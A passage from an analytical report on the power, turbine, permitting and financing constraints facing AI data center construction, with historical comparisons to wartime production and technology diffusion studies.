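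The data center gives up little in return. The 1% downtime that Meta already accepts at many of its AI data centers is about 88 hours a year. At Patel's figure, a one-gigawatt site that shut down completely for that long at the grid operator's request would lose about $100 million in rent, while opening a year earlier would bring in $10 billion. The site might not need to shut down at all if it had its own batteries or generators, or if it could pause a training run or send users' requests to a data center in another region.

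Flexible connections become less attractive as more sites adopt them. The first few data centers can use the spare capacity on a line for nearly the whole year. Later ones share what is left, so the grid operator has to ask them to cut their power use more often, and at some point the utility has to build the upgrades anyway. Flexible connections also can't make up for a lack of power plants. If a region is short of electricity for hundreds of hours a year, its data centers will spend those hours switched off or running on their own power.

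## How long new power generation takes

Where the grid has no electricity to spare, a new data center needs new generation, either at a distant power plant or on its own site. A large gas turbine ordered at the end of 2026 will probably arrive in about 2031. Smaller generators can arrive sooner, but a developer who relies on them has to do much of a utility's work, including getting air permits, securing gas and keeping the power on.

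### Routes to a gigawatt

The table compares the main ways to supply a gigawatt of steady power in the United States. The turbine figures come mostly from the manufacturers. Most of the engine and fuel cell figures come from *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, a SemiAnalysis report by Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026). Much of the permitting and construction can happen while a developer waits for equipment, so the times in the two columns overlap.

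| Route | Wait for equipment | Permits and construction | Yearly supply | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | 3 to 5 years or more | 4–6 years for a whole combined-cycle plant, including the wait | About 20 GW from GE Vernova and 15–16 GW from Siemens Energy, for all customers worldwide | Few free production slots before 2031 |
| Small turbines and engines | Past 2030 for many new turbine orders, less for engines | A year or more for many air permits; many sites aim to open in 2027–28 | One engine maker, INNIO, made 3.5 GW in 2025 and plans about 10 GW in 2030 | Air pollution limits and gas supply |
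| Fuel cells | About 4 months for 100 MW, by the main maker's account | Lighter air permits, but still a gas pipeline | About 2 GW planned by the main maker for the end of 2026 | Nobody has run them off-grid at this scale |
| Solar with batteries | Usually months, longer for transformers | About 1–2 years | More than 20 GW each of solar and batteries in the United States | Needs at least 4 GW of panels and a lot of land |
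| Restarted reactors | Most equipment already exists | About 3–4 years | A little over 2 GW in total | Very few suitable reactors |
| New reactors | Several years for the largest parts | About 15 years for the latest American pair | 2.2 GW opened in 2023–24 | Cost and time |

Nuclear plants run day and night without a gas pipeline, but they can't add much capacity this decade. Constellation announced in September 2024 that it would restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to supply Microsoft. It first planned to reopen the reactor in 2028, then changed the date to 2027. Owners also plan to restart Palisades in Michigan and Duane Arnold in Iowa, but few other closed American reactors are in good enough condition. The newest American reactors are two at Vogtle in Georgia, whose owners applied for a license in 2008, received it in 2012 and opened the reactors in 2023 and 2024.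 The next pair could be faster because regulators have already approved the design, but it would still open well into the 2030s.

Solar panels are quick to install, but even at a sunny site they produce on average only about a quarter of their rated output. Supplying a steady gigawatt therefore takes at least 4 gigawatts of panels, plus batteries for the night and another power source for cloudy weeks. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States to add over 20 gigawatts each of solar and batteries a year. But solar plants all produce at the same hours, so grid planners rely on less from each new one. Ontiveros and colleagues expect barely 15 gigawatts a year of new capacity from all sources, counting only what planners can rely on.

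The companies Crusoe and Redwood Materials have run a small data center in Nevada on solar power since June 2025. It has 12 megawatts of panels and 63 megawatt-hours of used car batteries. Crusoe reported that it was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, but the site has the grid as a backup, so this doesn't show that a solar data center can run without the grid.

### How long the turbine queue is

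A gas turbine burns gas in compressed air, and the hot exhaust spins a generator. A combined-cycle plant also uses the exhaust to boil water for a steam turbine. It gets more electricity from the same gas but takes longer to build, partly because it needs boilermakers, and the United States has only about 10,200 of them. The largest gas turbines produce around 400 megawatts each. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power make most of them.

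GE Vernova's customers had ordered or reserved 116 gigawatts of gas equipment by the end of June 2026, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). Of this, 53 gigawatts were firm orders and 63 were *slot reservations*, which hold a place in the production schedule until the customer places a firm order. Nine months earlier, the total was 62 gigawatts, according to GE Vernova's results. In the second quarter, customers ordered or reserved about 19 gigawatts, while the company shipped 3.

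Shipping 3 gigawatts a quarter is only 12 a year. GE Vernova said in July that it was on track for an annual rate of 20 gigawatts in the third quarter, and it plans to reach 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030. If it meets those targets, stays at 20 gigawatts in 2027 and produces 27 in 2029, it will work through its orders as follows:

| Period | Output | Total since mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2026 | 10 GW | 10 GW |
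| 2027 | 20 GW | 30 GW |
| 2028 | 24 GW | 54 GW |
| 2029 | 27 GW | 81 GW |
| 2030 | 30 GW | 111 GW |
| 2031 | 30 GW | 141 GW |

On this schedule, the company finishes the 116 gigawatts in early 2031, so a customer who joined the queue in mid-2026 would wait a little under five years. This estimate fits chief executive Scott Strazik's statement in July that the company was taking reservations for 2031, as reported by Martucci (2026) in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. If output stayed at 20 gigawatts a year, the same customer would wait until spring 2032.

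The queue has since grown. In October, Strazik said he expected at least 130 gigawatts under contract by the end of the year, according to dpa-AFX's *GE Vernova wächst weiter rasant*. A customer who orders then would wait until about the end of 2031. If many reservation holders dropped out, the wait would be much shorter, since the firm orders from June alone would be complete by the end of 2028. So far, reservation holders are mostly going ahead, and they turned 10 gigawatts of reservations into firm orders in the second quarter.

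Utility Dive reports that Siemens Energy had a gas turbine backlog of 69 gigawatts at the end of June and could deliver 15–16 gigawatts this year. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take about four and a half years. But a new customer may not have to wait that long, because some existing customers want their turbines later. When the backlog was about 60 gigawatts, or nearly four years of output, S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026) reported that the company was fully booked only until fiscal 2028. Slots for 2029 and 2030 were still available but filling quickly.

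Javier Cavada, who runs Mitsubishi Power's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said that lead times for gas turbines had risen from two years just after the pandemic to five years or more (S&P Global, *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand*, 2026). The company is signing contracts for delivery between 2031 and 2034.

### Why manufacturers expand cautiously

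Cavada put current demand for gas-fired capacity at more than 100 gigawatts a year, compared with an average of 30 in the decade before the pandemic. Manufacturers remember having too much factory capacity in that decade. In 2017 Siemens estimated that the world would buy about 110 large turbines a year, while the industry could build about 400. Siemens and General Electric, GE Vernova's former parent, each announced thousands of job cuts in their power businesses that year.

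A similar fall could follow the current boom. Siemens Energy expects the market to reach 110–120 gigawatts a year, including a base of 70–80 that it thinks doesn't depend on AI. If the AI demand disappeared, sales would fall by about a third, and factories built for AI customers would stand idle, as fabs would if chip demand fell.

Manufacturers are therefore adding capacity in ways that limit their losses. GE Vernova had installed about 325 new machines in its existing factories by mid-2026, and Strazik expects most of the growth to 30 gigawatts to fit inside those factories. Siemens Energy plans to raise its capacity for large turbines from about 35 units to 50 in 2027, and for medium-sized turbines from 80 to about 100 by 2028.

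Turbine manufacturers also earn more from each unit while supply is short. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* reports that GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt in 2026 to be nearly 50% higher than in 2025. A manufacturer that doubled its output could lose some of that gain.

Some of the demand is also speculative. Holbrook and colleagues describe buyers who pay deposits on turbines without having a data center site, then sell their places in the queue. In one published deal, the new buyer paid 16% more than the fixed price of the equipment, or 46% more once all costs were included. A manufacturer that built a factory for these buyers could find that several of them had ordered for the same data center.

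### Why quoted waits differ

Published waits for gas turbines range from about three years to seven, partly because some cover only the turbine and others the whole plant. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give three to four years for the turbine, up from about 18 months. They estimate that a whole gas plant now takes at least four years, and a combined-cycle plant up to six. The seven-year figure comes from adding two years, to install and test a combined-cycle plant, to Mitsubishi's five-year wait.

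Reported waits also depend on the starting date. Siemens Energy usually turns a reservation into a firm order within six to twelve months, and a customer who counts from the firm order leaves that time out. A buyer who takes over another customer's slot may report only the last year or two of the full wait.

The wait for a turbine also depends on its size and manufacturer. A developer should ask each supplier when a particular model could arrive, then add the time needed to install it.

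### Generating power on site

*Behind-the-meter generation* is power made on the customer's side of the utility meter, usually on the customer's own site. Some data centers have no grid connection and rely on it entirely. Others run their own plant until the utility connects them, then keep it as backup or move the generators elsewhere.

A site can also have a small grid connection. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of a 1,000-megawatt data center with 1,200 megawatts of generators and permission to draw 250 megawatts from the grid. The generators can normally power the whole site. If they all stopped, the site would have to shut down 750 megawatts of equipment or get that power elsewhere, for example from batteries.

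The generators are often small. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, is designed for 1.4 gigawatts of IT power and uses more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 megawatts each. Together they can produce over 2.1 gigawatts. The extra capacity is for cooling, other overhead and reserve.

A site needs less spare capacity if it uses many small engines instead of a few large turbines. Suppose a site needs 1,000 megawatts, and each generator is out of service 5% of the time, independently of the others. With 4-megawatt engines, 250 would be enough if they all worked. With 275, or 10% extra, the site would have full power about 99.8% of the time. With 400-megawatt turbines, three would be enough if they all worked, but the site would need five to have full power about as often. Five turbines total 2,000 megawatts, twice what the site uses.

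Engines sometimes fail together. A broken gas pipeline, for example, stops all of them, so some sites need a second pipeline or stored liquefied gas. Holbrook and colleagues put the average availability of the American grid at about 99.93%, which is hard to match with a single fuel supply.

Separate backup generators cost about $1 million per megawatt, or about $1 billion for a gigawatt, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. They find that developers tend to buy these generators when expecting a grid connection within about two years. Sites that will stay off the grid for much longer often rely on spare engines instead, and many AI companies now accept more downtime.

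AI training is also unusually hard for a small power plant to supply, because thousands of chips start and stop work together, making their power use jump up and down. At Colossus 1, the load swung by 10–20 megawatts several times a second. These swings can wear out a generator's shaft, and xAI installed 150 megawatts of Tesla batteries to absorb them. Large drops in load can also push a turbine below about half power, where its emissions rise sharply.

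Fuel cells, solar panels and batteries may also deliver too little current during a short circuit to trip ordinary circuit breakers. Engines and turbines briefly deliver five to ten times their normal current, which is enough to trip them, but these other sources deliver at most about twice theirs. An off-grid site that uses them therefore needs extra equipment, such as *synchronous condensers*, heavy spinning machines that supply the missing current. Fuel cells also need supercapacitors to handle sudden changes in load. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that Project Jupiter, the Stargate site in New Mexico, would need about 1,600 megawatts of supercapacitors. The largest existing installation they found has 58 megawatts.

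### Air permits and gas pipelines

A developer who avoids the grid connection still needs an air permit for the generators. American regulators consider a plant's *potential to emit*, the pollution it would produce if it ran at full power all year. A plant that could emit more than 250 tons of one pollutant a year usually goes through a long review with air-quality modeling and public comment. The threshold is 100 tons for combined-cycle plants, and 25 tons of nitrogen oxides in Dallas and Houston, where ozone levels already exceed a federal standard.

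A large site can easily pass these limits. An illustrative emission rate for generators with pollution controls is 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, 259 megawatts running all year would emit 250 tons, and a one-gigawatt plant would emit nearly four times as much.

Project Jupiter's developers tried to stay below the threshold by dividing the site into two gas plants. In November 2025 they applied for permits and promised to restrict each plant's operation, so that one would emit 248.9 tons a year. The state's environment department said it couldn't enforce a limit that close to the threshold, so the developers lowered both plants' limits to 245 tons. After more than 7,000 public comments, they withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which they expect to emit about 37 tons a year. In August the New Mexico Supreme Court paused the new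 permit proceeding.

Other states issue permits faster. Texas approved a 560-megawatt fuel cell plant in less than four weeks, for a fee of $900. The plant got a standard permit, which shows only that the equipment meets rules written in advance. The developer didn't have to prove that it had a customer, financing or gas.

Getting gas to a power plant can take longer than getting the plant's permit. A new 13-mile pipeline in Louisiana, for the utility plants that will power Meta's Hyperion site, is due to open 19 months after the pipeline company filed for federal approval. In Texas, a developer needs only the state's approval for most of the work on its own pipeline, but it can't force landowners to sell, so one refusal can mean a new route. At Project Jupiter, the pipeline company still had no approved route when it missed its August 2026 opening date. It then filed a new date of February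 2027, which depended on unusually fast federal approval.

Gas contracts are useful evidence of what a developer really plans to build. The developer of the Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas has applied for an air permit for 5,230 megawatts of generators but has contracted enough gas to run only about 750 megawatts. It may sign more contracts later, or it may have asked for a larger permit than it needs.

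### Forecast and installed capacity

The title of *US Grid Constraints* includes a figure of more than 40 gigawatts of behind-the-meter data centers by 2028, followed by a question mark. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that American data centers running on their own power will have a total of 3 gigawatts of IT power by the end of 2026. To reach 40 gigawatts two years later, that total would have to grow about 3.7-fold each year. If it doubled each year, it would reach 12 gigawatts.

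The two figures may not measure the same thing. The generators at the Shackelford County site can produce about 1.5 times its IT power. If the 40 gigawatts is generator capacity, it would support about 27 gigawatts of IT power at that ratio, and installed capacity would have to triple each year.

Enough equipment is on order for growth on that scale. SemiAnalysis counts 75 gigawatts of firm orders for on-site AI power, including about 20 gigawatts from the second quarter of 2026. At the Shackelford ratio, that would support about 50 gigawatts of IT power. But an order doesn't guarantee a permit, a pipeline or electricians to install the equipment, and SemiAnalysis also finds that firm orders from failed projects are starting to reach the resale market. Forty gigawatts of IT power by the end of 2028 therefore looks like the high end of what is possible.

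### When paying for speed makes sense

Holbrook and colleagues estimate that an off-grid power plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power. They argue that an AI company can earn up to $100 billion a year from the same gigawatt, so the plant would pay for itself in about 20 days. That is a best case in which customers pay for everything the chips produce, but companies also use chips for training, research and free users.

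A more cautious test assumes that the plant has no resale value once the grid connection arrives. It also assumes that on-site electricity costs twice as much as grid power. On Patel's figures, a gigawatt rents for about $10 billion a year, and doubling the price of power would add roughly $700 million, for a total electricity bill of about $1.4 billion. The plant then has to bring the opening forward by at least this much to pay for itself:

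| Owner's situation | Lost by waiting a year | Time the plant must save |
|---|---|---|
| Has bought the chips and would earn $100 billion from them | $100 billion, less electricity | 19 days |
| Has bought the chips and would earn $30 billion from them | $30 billion, less electricity | 2 months |
| Has bought the chips and would rent them out | $10 billion, less electricity | 7 months |
| Can delay buying the chips, with a profit of 30% of rent | $3 billion, less the extra cost of power | 26 months |

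An owner with idle chips has good reason to buy generators rather than wait for a grid connection. Even a company that only rents out its chips would recover the cost if the generators got them running seven months sooner, and the wait for a grid connection can be years longer than that. If the company could resell the generators for half their price, it would need to save three and a half months.

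An owner that can delay buying the chips has much less to gain from building a power plant, because it can use the money elsewhere while it waits. The plant would need to save more than two years to be worthwhile. A flexible grid connection may suit this owner better, since it can save one or two years without the cost of a full power plant.

Buying someone else's turbine slot only makes another project wait, as does paying extra for an earlier transformer. Engines are more promising because manufacturers are responding to demand. SemiAnalysis counts 22 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centers, up from 12 a year earlier. Caterpillar is nearly tripling its output of large engines from the 2024 level.

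## How earlier industrial build-outs compare

By 1943 American shipyards could build a cargo ship in about six weeks, while electricity took nearly forty years to become the main source of power in American factories. The first figure measures how long it takes to build one more unit of a known type, and the second measures how long a new technology takes to spread. Writers on AI can support almost any forecast with such figures because the two are easy to confuse. Someone who confused them could conclude that AI data centers will take until the 2050s to build, or that every office will use AI agents as soon as the next data centers open.

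The speed of earlier industrial build-outs can be measured in three ways. The lead time of a single plant is usually two to four years. The time an industry needs to raise its yearly output tenfold varies much more, and ranged from about six months to more than three years in the United States during the Second World War. An invention typically takes 20 to 70 years to come into wide use.

### Building one plant

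Economists call the lead time of a plant its *time-to-build*. In *The Facts About Time-to-Build*, Koeva Brooks (2000) collected dates from newspapers and trade journals for a sample of listed companies. New plants took around two years to build in most industries. Larger projects generally didn't take longer, and only 9% of the companies delayed or abandoned their plans.

The US Census Bureau's *Average Number of Months from Start to Completion* gives a similar figure of 18.7 months for private manufacturing projects that cost at least $10 million and finished in 2018–2019. Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein (2024), in *On Commercial Construction Activity's Long and Variable Lags*, found that American commercial projects also spend about a year and a half in planning before construction starts, and that developers abandon roughly 40% of them at that stage. A high dropout rate is therefore normal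 in construction, although the rate for planned data centers is probably higher.

*K Wasn't Built in a Day* (Fernandes and Rigato, 2025) covers more than 100,000 Indian projects, from steel plants to airport terminals. The roughly 43,000 completed projects took a median of two and a half years from announcement and an average of about three and a half, and one in ten took a decade or more. These figures leave out abandoned projects, and the database lost track of about 30% of all the projects.

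In the Indian data, a project that costs 1% more takes about 0.18% longer, so one that costs ten times as much takes about 50% longer. That relationship can be used to check roughly whether fabs are slow to build for their size. The average American project in the Census Bureau's group cost $46 million, and the structure of a leading-edge fab costs around $5 billion, or about 110 times as much. At the Indian rate, the fab should take 2.3 times as long as the average project, or about 43 months. Exyte allows 24 months for fab construction in the United States and 13 in Taiwan. The comparison is imprecise because it applies an Indian pattern to much larger American projects, but it gives no reason to think that fab builders are slow.

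Construction times for data centers also look ordinary. In *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, Lovely (2026) puts shell construction at 18–24 months in most American markets, and the three finished gigawatt sites took 16 to 29 months. The wait for power is longer, at four years on average according to Lovely.

Companies can also change the speed of a project after it starts. Fernandes and Rigato cite the Pentagon, where crews worked around the clock and the cost rose from a budgeted $35 million to $63 million. Their main evidence comes from India, where commercial banks had to set aside more money for bad loans after a central bank audit in 2015. Companies that relied on the worst-affected banks could then borrow less, which gave them more reason to want income early. They started fewer projects but finished existing ones sooner, especially those already near completion.

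The effects were modest: a company with one standard deviation more exposure to the squeeze was 6% more likely to complete a project in a given period and started 7.5% fewer projects. Koeva Brooks had found that booms and recessions made no difference to construction times, but a national average could hide this kind of variation between companies. The Indian pattern suggests that if lenders to AI companies pulled back, data centers close to completion would still open, and the shortfall would appear two or three years later.

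### Raising an industry's output tenfold

An industry can grow quickly by starting many plants at once, even if each one takes the usual time to build. The US government arranged this for several industries during the Second World War.

The first Liberty ship, a plain cargo ship, took about eight months from the laying of the keel to delivery at the end of 1941. By 1943 the average was about six weeks, because workers welded large sections in advance and cranes lifted them into place. Meanwhile, American yards raised their yearly output of merchant ships of all kinds from about 1.1 million deadweight tons to 19 million. Faster construction would let the same berths produce almost six times as many ships, so new yards and berths must have contributed roughly another factor of three to the 17-fold growth in output.

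Yards built Liberty ships quickly partly because the ships had an outdated engine. Modern ships used steam turbines, but the navy needed all the turbines and gears that American factories could make, so Liberty ships got an older type of piston engine that many more workshops could build. This made the ships slow, and yards began to deliver a faster, turbine-driven successor only in 1944. Welding also caused problems, as some hulls cracked in cold water and a few ships broke in two. In July 1942 the government cancelled a large new shipyard in New Orleans because there wasn't enough steel to supply it.

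Ford's bomber factory at Willow Run, near Detroit, started more slowly. Construction began in the spring of 1941, and by the end of 1942 the factory had produced only a few dozen B-24 bombers. Ford had planned to stamp out parts with expensive steel dies, as it did for cars, but the air force kept changing the design, so Ford had to alter the dies. Workers were scarce and had nowhere nearby to live. The factory reached its goal of about one bomber an hour in the spring of 1944, three years after construction began. Chipmakers today face a similar delay while they increase production at a new factory.

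Synthetic rubber became urgent when Japan captured most of the world's rubber plantations in early 1942. German companies had already developed the main process, so American engineers had to scale it up rather than invent it. The government paid about $700 million for about 50 plants, and private companies ran them using a common recipe. American output rose from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to 230,000 in 1943 and more than 750,000 in 1944. The plants competed with aviation-fuel refineries for valves and other equipment, and many used costly grain alcohol as a raw material.

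Penicillin production grew fastest, with American output rising from about 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944. Companies switched from growing the mold in bottles and shallow pans to growing it in deep tanks, which Pfizer installed in a former ice factory in Brooklyn. Researchers also found and bred strains of mold that produced far more penicillin. The price of a dose fell from about $20 in 1943 to less than a dollar by 1946. Most civilians had to wait until 1945 to get the drug.

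Output that grows by a factor of G in t years takes t × ln 10 / ln G years to grow tenfold at the same rate. The table applies this formula to American wartime output, using figures for all military aircraft rather than for a single bomber factory.

| Product | Output at start | Output at end | Growth | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | 21 billion units (1943) | 1,663 billion units (1944) | 79-fold | 6 months |
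| Synthetic rubber | 8,000 tons (1941) | 230,000 tons (1943) | 29-fold | 16 months |
| Merchant ships | 1.1 million tons (1941) | 19 million tons (1943) | 17-fold | 19 months |
| Military aircraft | About 6,000 (1940) | About 96,000 (1944) | 16-fold | 40 months |

Output grew fastest where it started from almost nothing. Penicillin was barely out of the laboratory in 1943, so a few good factories could multiply total production many times over, whereas the aircraft industry was already substantial in 1940.

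Guaranteed government orders were probably the most important cause of this growth. A manufacturer didn't have to guess whether demand would last, because the government was the customer and often owned the factory. The government also allocated scarce materials, let competitors share patents and research, and stopped the production of civilian cars in February 1942, which freed workers and machine tools. Military spending reached around 40% of national output, and drivers had to live with rationed tires and fuel. Willow Run stopped making bombers in 1945, and taxpayers bore the losses on plants that nobody needed after the war. Turbine makers and ASML's suppliers now bear that risk themselves.

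Governments can also increase construction in peacetime, though less forcefully. American factory building surged recently despite higher interest rates, and *From Plans to Starts* (Brandsaas, Kurtzman and Nichols, 2025) attributes the surge partly to the CHIPS Act and the Inflation Reduction Act.

### From invention to wide use

Most of the long timelines in the history of technology come from studies that start counting at the invention. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, compare 13 technologies. They date invention to the first laboratory test of a working prototype, and market introduction to the first commercial sale or, for power plants, the first commercial unit on the grid. They count a technology as in wide use once the number in service, or the installed capacity, reaches 20% of its peak, or 20% of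 the latest figure if it hasn't peaked yet.

| Technology and market | Invention | Market introduction | Wide use | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCD televisions, world | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 20 |
| Cash machines, UK | 1964 | 1971 | 1986 | 22 |
| LED lights, UK | 1992 | 2002 | Not by 2016 | 24 so far |
| Video recorders, UK | 1956 | 1975 | 1983 | 27 |
| Lithium-ion batteries, world | 1979 | 1991 | 2006 | 27 |
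| Mobile phones, US | 1970 | 1983 | 1999 | 29 |
| Compact fluorescent bulbs, UK | 1976 | 1981 | 2008 | 32 |
| Nuclear power, France | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 39 |
| Wind power, Denmark | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 | 40 |
| Cathode-ray televisions, US | 1912 | 1938 | 1956 | 44 |
| Combined-cycle gas plants, UK | 1949 | 1990 | 1995 | 46 |
| Solar power, Germany | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 55 |
| Cars, US | 1885 | 1908 | 1954 | 69 |

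The median time from the start of development to wide use was 32 years. Development, which ended at market introduction, and deployment, which followed it, each took a median of 18 years. Development ranged from 5 years for LCD televisions and compact fluorescent bulbs to 37 for solar power. Deployment ranged from 8 years for video recorders to 46 for cars, with the exception of combined-cycle gas plants, which reached wide use in Britain in only five years after European restrictions on gas-fired power, in force from 1975, ended in 1990. Manufacturers had been selling large combined-cycle plants in Japan and France since 1970.

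Power generation technologies took a median of 43 years to spread, compared with 27 for consumer products. Gross and colleagues suggest that this is partly because power stations last for decades and owners replace them slowly. Products that took over an existing job also spread faster than products that needed new infrastructure or habits, although the groups are too small for a firm conclusion.

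The car's figure of 69 years depends heavily on the definition of wide use, which is 20% of the latest total. Americans had 258 million household vehicles in 2014, so by this test cars reached wide use only in 1954, when there were about 53 million. Most people would say that cars were common in the United States long before that. The definition works badly for anything that is still growing fast. A stock that grows 2.5-fold a year was at 20% of its present size 21 months ago, whatever the present date. ChatGPT passed 200 million weekly users, a fifth of its mid-2026 total, less than two years after its release. By this test it reached wide use faster than anything in the sample, but that date will move later if it keeps growing. The sample also contains no failures, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a new technology is to spread at all.

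### The long early phase

New technologies usually spend years being built in small numbers and small sizes before they grow. Wilson (2012) found in *Historical Diffusion and Growth of Energy Technologies* that manufacturers tended to build many small units before attempting large ones. Steam turbines in coal plants rarely exceeded 200 megawatts in their first fifty years of commercial use, then grew to around 1,000 megawatts after rapid increases in the 1950s and 1960s. Wilson warns against large jumps in size before engineers have gained experience with smaller units.

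Bento and Wilson (2014), in *Formative Phase Lengths for a Sample of Energy Technologies*, estimated the length of this early phase. It starts when companies begin to sell the technology regularly and, in their preferred measure, ends when 2.5% of potential users have adopted it. Their central estimates for 16 technologies have a median of about 20 years and an average of 22, which is raised by the 85 years for stationary steam engines. Nuclear power took 13 years, jet aircraft 7, and catalytic cracking, a method of refining oil, 4.

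Those three fast cases all grew out of the Second World War, when military buyers wanted results at almost any price and companies shared their inventions. Wartime pressure therefore seems to have shortened both the early phase and the expansion that followed.

AI hardware went through most of its early phase in other markets. Nvidia had sold graphics chips for games since the 1990s, and cloud companies had built large data centers for more than a decade before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Developers also build gigawatt data centers by repeating a moderately sized building. At Abilene, for example, Crusoe could learn from the first buildings while it built the rest.

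Some newer power systems for data centers haven't had this kind of preparation. Project Jupiter's fuel cells, for example, would need almost 30 times the supercapacitor capacity of the largest known installation, and Wilson's warning applies directly to a jump of that size.

### Whether energy transitions can be fast

Benjamin Sovacool's *How long will it take?* (2016) challenged the usual view that energy systems take decades or centuries to change. His examples of faster change include nuclear power in France, bottled cooking gas in Indonesia, improved stoves in China and cars in Brazil that run on either petrol or ethanol.

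In *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, Grubler, Wilson and Nemet reply that Sovacool's cases differ in kind from the slow ones. They first object that he measures the time until a technology reaches a 25% share, while the studies he criticises use 50%. They say this halves the times. But on the S-shaped logistic curve they use themselves, the time between two shares is proportional to the difference in ln(s / (1 − s)), where s is the share. Going from 1% to 25% therefore takes about three quarters of the time needed to go from 1% to 50%. The lower threshold would halve the time only if the count started at 10%. Even after they double Sovacool's figures, most of his cases take 6 to 32 years, compared with 47 to 69 for the slow transitions, so the threshold can't explain the difference.

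Their objection to the Brazilian case is stronger. Sovacool counts the share of new cars sold that could run on both gasoline and ethanol, which reached 90% in 2009. In 2010 only 40% of the cars on the road could use both fuels, and domestic ethanol supplied 18% of the energy used in road transport. The distinction between new sales and total stock also applies to AI. A jump in yearly chip sales changes the total stock of chips quickly, because sales are large compared with the stock, but a jump in new power plants changes the grid much more slowly.

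Grubler and colleagues also argue that Sovacool leaves out the early phase. Most of the countries he studied adopted a technology that others had already tested, or replaced one device without changing the system around it. The dates for French nuclear power in Gross and colleagues' sample support this argument. French nuclear power took 18 years to go from invention to the first commercial reactor, and another 21 to reach wide use. A count that starts with the French building program of the 1970s leaves out most of those 39 years.

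The railways show how much the size of the change matters. Grubler and colleagues measure the time each change took to go from 10% to 90% of its final extent:

| Change | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing steam locomotives on existing track | 12 years | 13 years |
| Improving existing track | 26 years | 27 years |
| Building the rail network | 54 years | 37 years |
| Building all transport networks | 80 years | 80 years |

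The two countries had opposite economic systems but similar times, which suggests that building a network takes long under either.

In their reply, *Further reflections on the temporality of energy transitions*, Sovacool and Geels (2016) accept that the speed of a transition depends on which part of the system one measures and at what scale. They call for more attention to cases in which falling costs or better technology speed up adoption. By then, the two sides disagreed mostly about which cases were relevant to climate policy, and both accepted that a proven product can spread quickly in a market that is ready for it.

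Grubler and colleagues also describe older research on how long companies took to adopt new industrial equipment. The times ranged from 2 years for tin cans in American breweries to 52 years for a textile process in Britain. Initial cost, expected profit and type of industry explained most of the variation. In one of the studies, a 2.3-fold rise in profitability offset a doubling of the initial cost. This supports the view that money can overcome delays when the only obstacle is the company's decision to buy.

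### Electric motors in factories

Factory electrification, which Narayanan and Kapoor compare with AI, is the best-known case of a technology being adopted slowly after it became available. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David used it to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. In 1899, 17 years after Edison's first central power stations opened, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share didn't reach half until around 1920.

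A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to each machine. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings and repair one line without stopping the others. But this usually required a new factory, and owners had little reason to scrap an old one that still made money.

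Expensive electricity also caused some of the delay. Power from central stations became much cheaper in the 1910s and 1920s, as utilities built larger plants and connected more customers. The case supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations change slowly, but it doesn't show that electricity was cheap and plentiful for the whole forty years.

### Which precedents fit AI hardware

Studies of single plants are the best comparison for the AI build-out, because fabs, data centers and gas plants are all familiar types of project that take close to the usual two to four years to build. Forecasters should also expect a long tail of late projects, as in the Indian data.

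The wartime programs are a much better comparison for some parts of the AI supply chain than for others. Data centers and small gas engines resemble Liberty ships, because many companies can make them to a standard design and developers can accept an older or less efficient machine to avoid a queue. EUV tools resemble the navy's turbines and gears, which the shipbuilders had to do without until the factories that made them had expanded. Chipmakers have a poorer substitute than the shipbuilders had, because AI chips made without EUV tools lose a lot of speed when they work together. A car factory also couldn't be converted to make the Zeiss mirrors that EUV tools need.

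Planned growth in output of the scarcest equipment is also far slower than wartime growth. If ASML raised its output by 30% every year, it would take almost nine years to grow tenfold. GE Vernova plans to go from 12 gigawatts of turbines a year in 2026 to 30 in 2030, and at that rate tenfold growth would take about ten years. The computing power of AI chips sold has grown much faster, increasing tenfold in 30 months. That is faster than American aircraft production grew during the war, but better chip designs account for much of the increase, so the comparison overstates how quickly the industry has expanded production. Better strains of mold similarly raised the output of each penicillin tank, but penicillin makers could also add tanks quickly.

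A government could remove manufacturers' fear of a slump by guaranteeing orders for turbines or EUV tools. The guarantees would probably help turbine makers sooner, because GE Vernova is already adding capacity inside its existing factories, while Zeiss would first have to train specialists.

The time earlier technologies took to go from invention to wide use is a poor guide to how fast companies can build more AI hardware, because it includes decades of development that AI hardware has already gone through. It is more relevant to untested power systems and to the organisations that use AI. The grid falls between these cases. Connecting one data center takes a few lines and a substation, but expanding the network for all of them is closer to the railway upgrades, which took more than 25 years.

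## Which link holds back computing capacity now

An input with a long lead time isn't scarce if buyers ordered enough of it early. Prices, rationing and unused stocks are therefore better evidence than lead times of what is holding back AI computing. In late 2026 they suggest that chips, and memory chips in particular, set the worldwide limit, while a lack of powered buildings holds back many sites. Financing is getting harder to obtain, but this hasn't yet stopped much construction.

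### Signs of a binding constraint

A data center can run only as much equipment as its scarcest input allows:

usable capacity = min(chips, power, building space)

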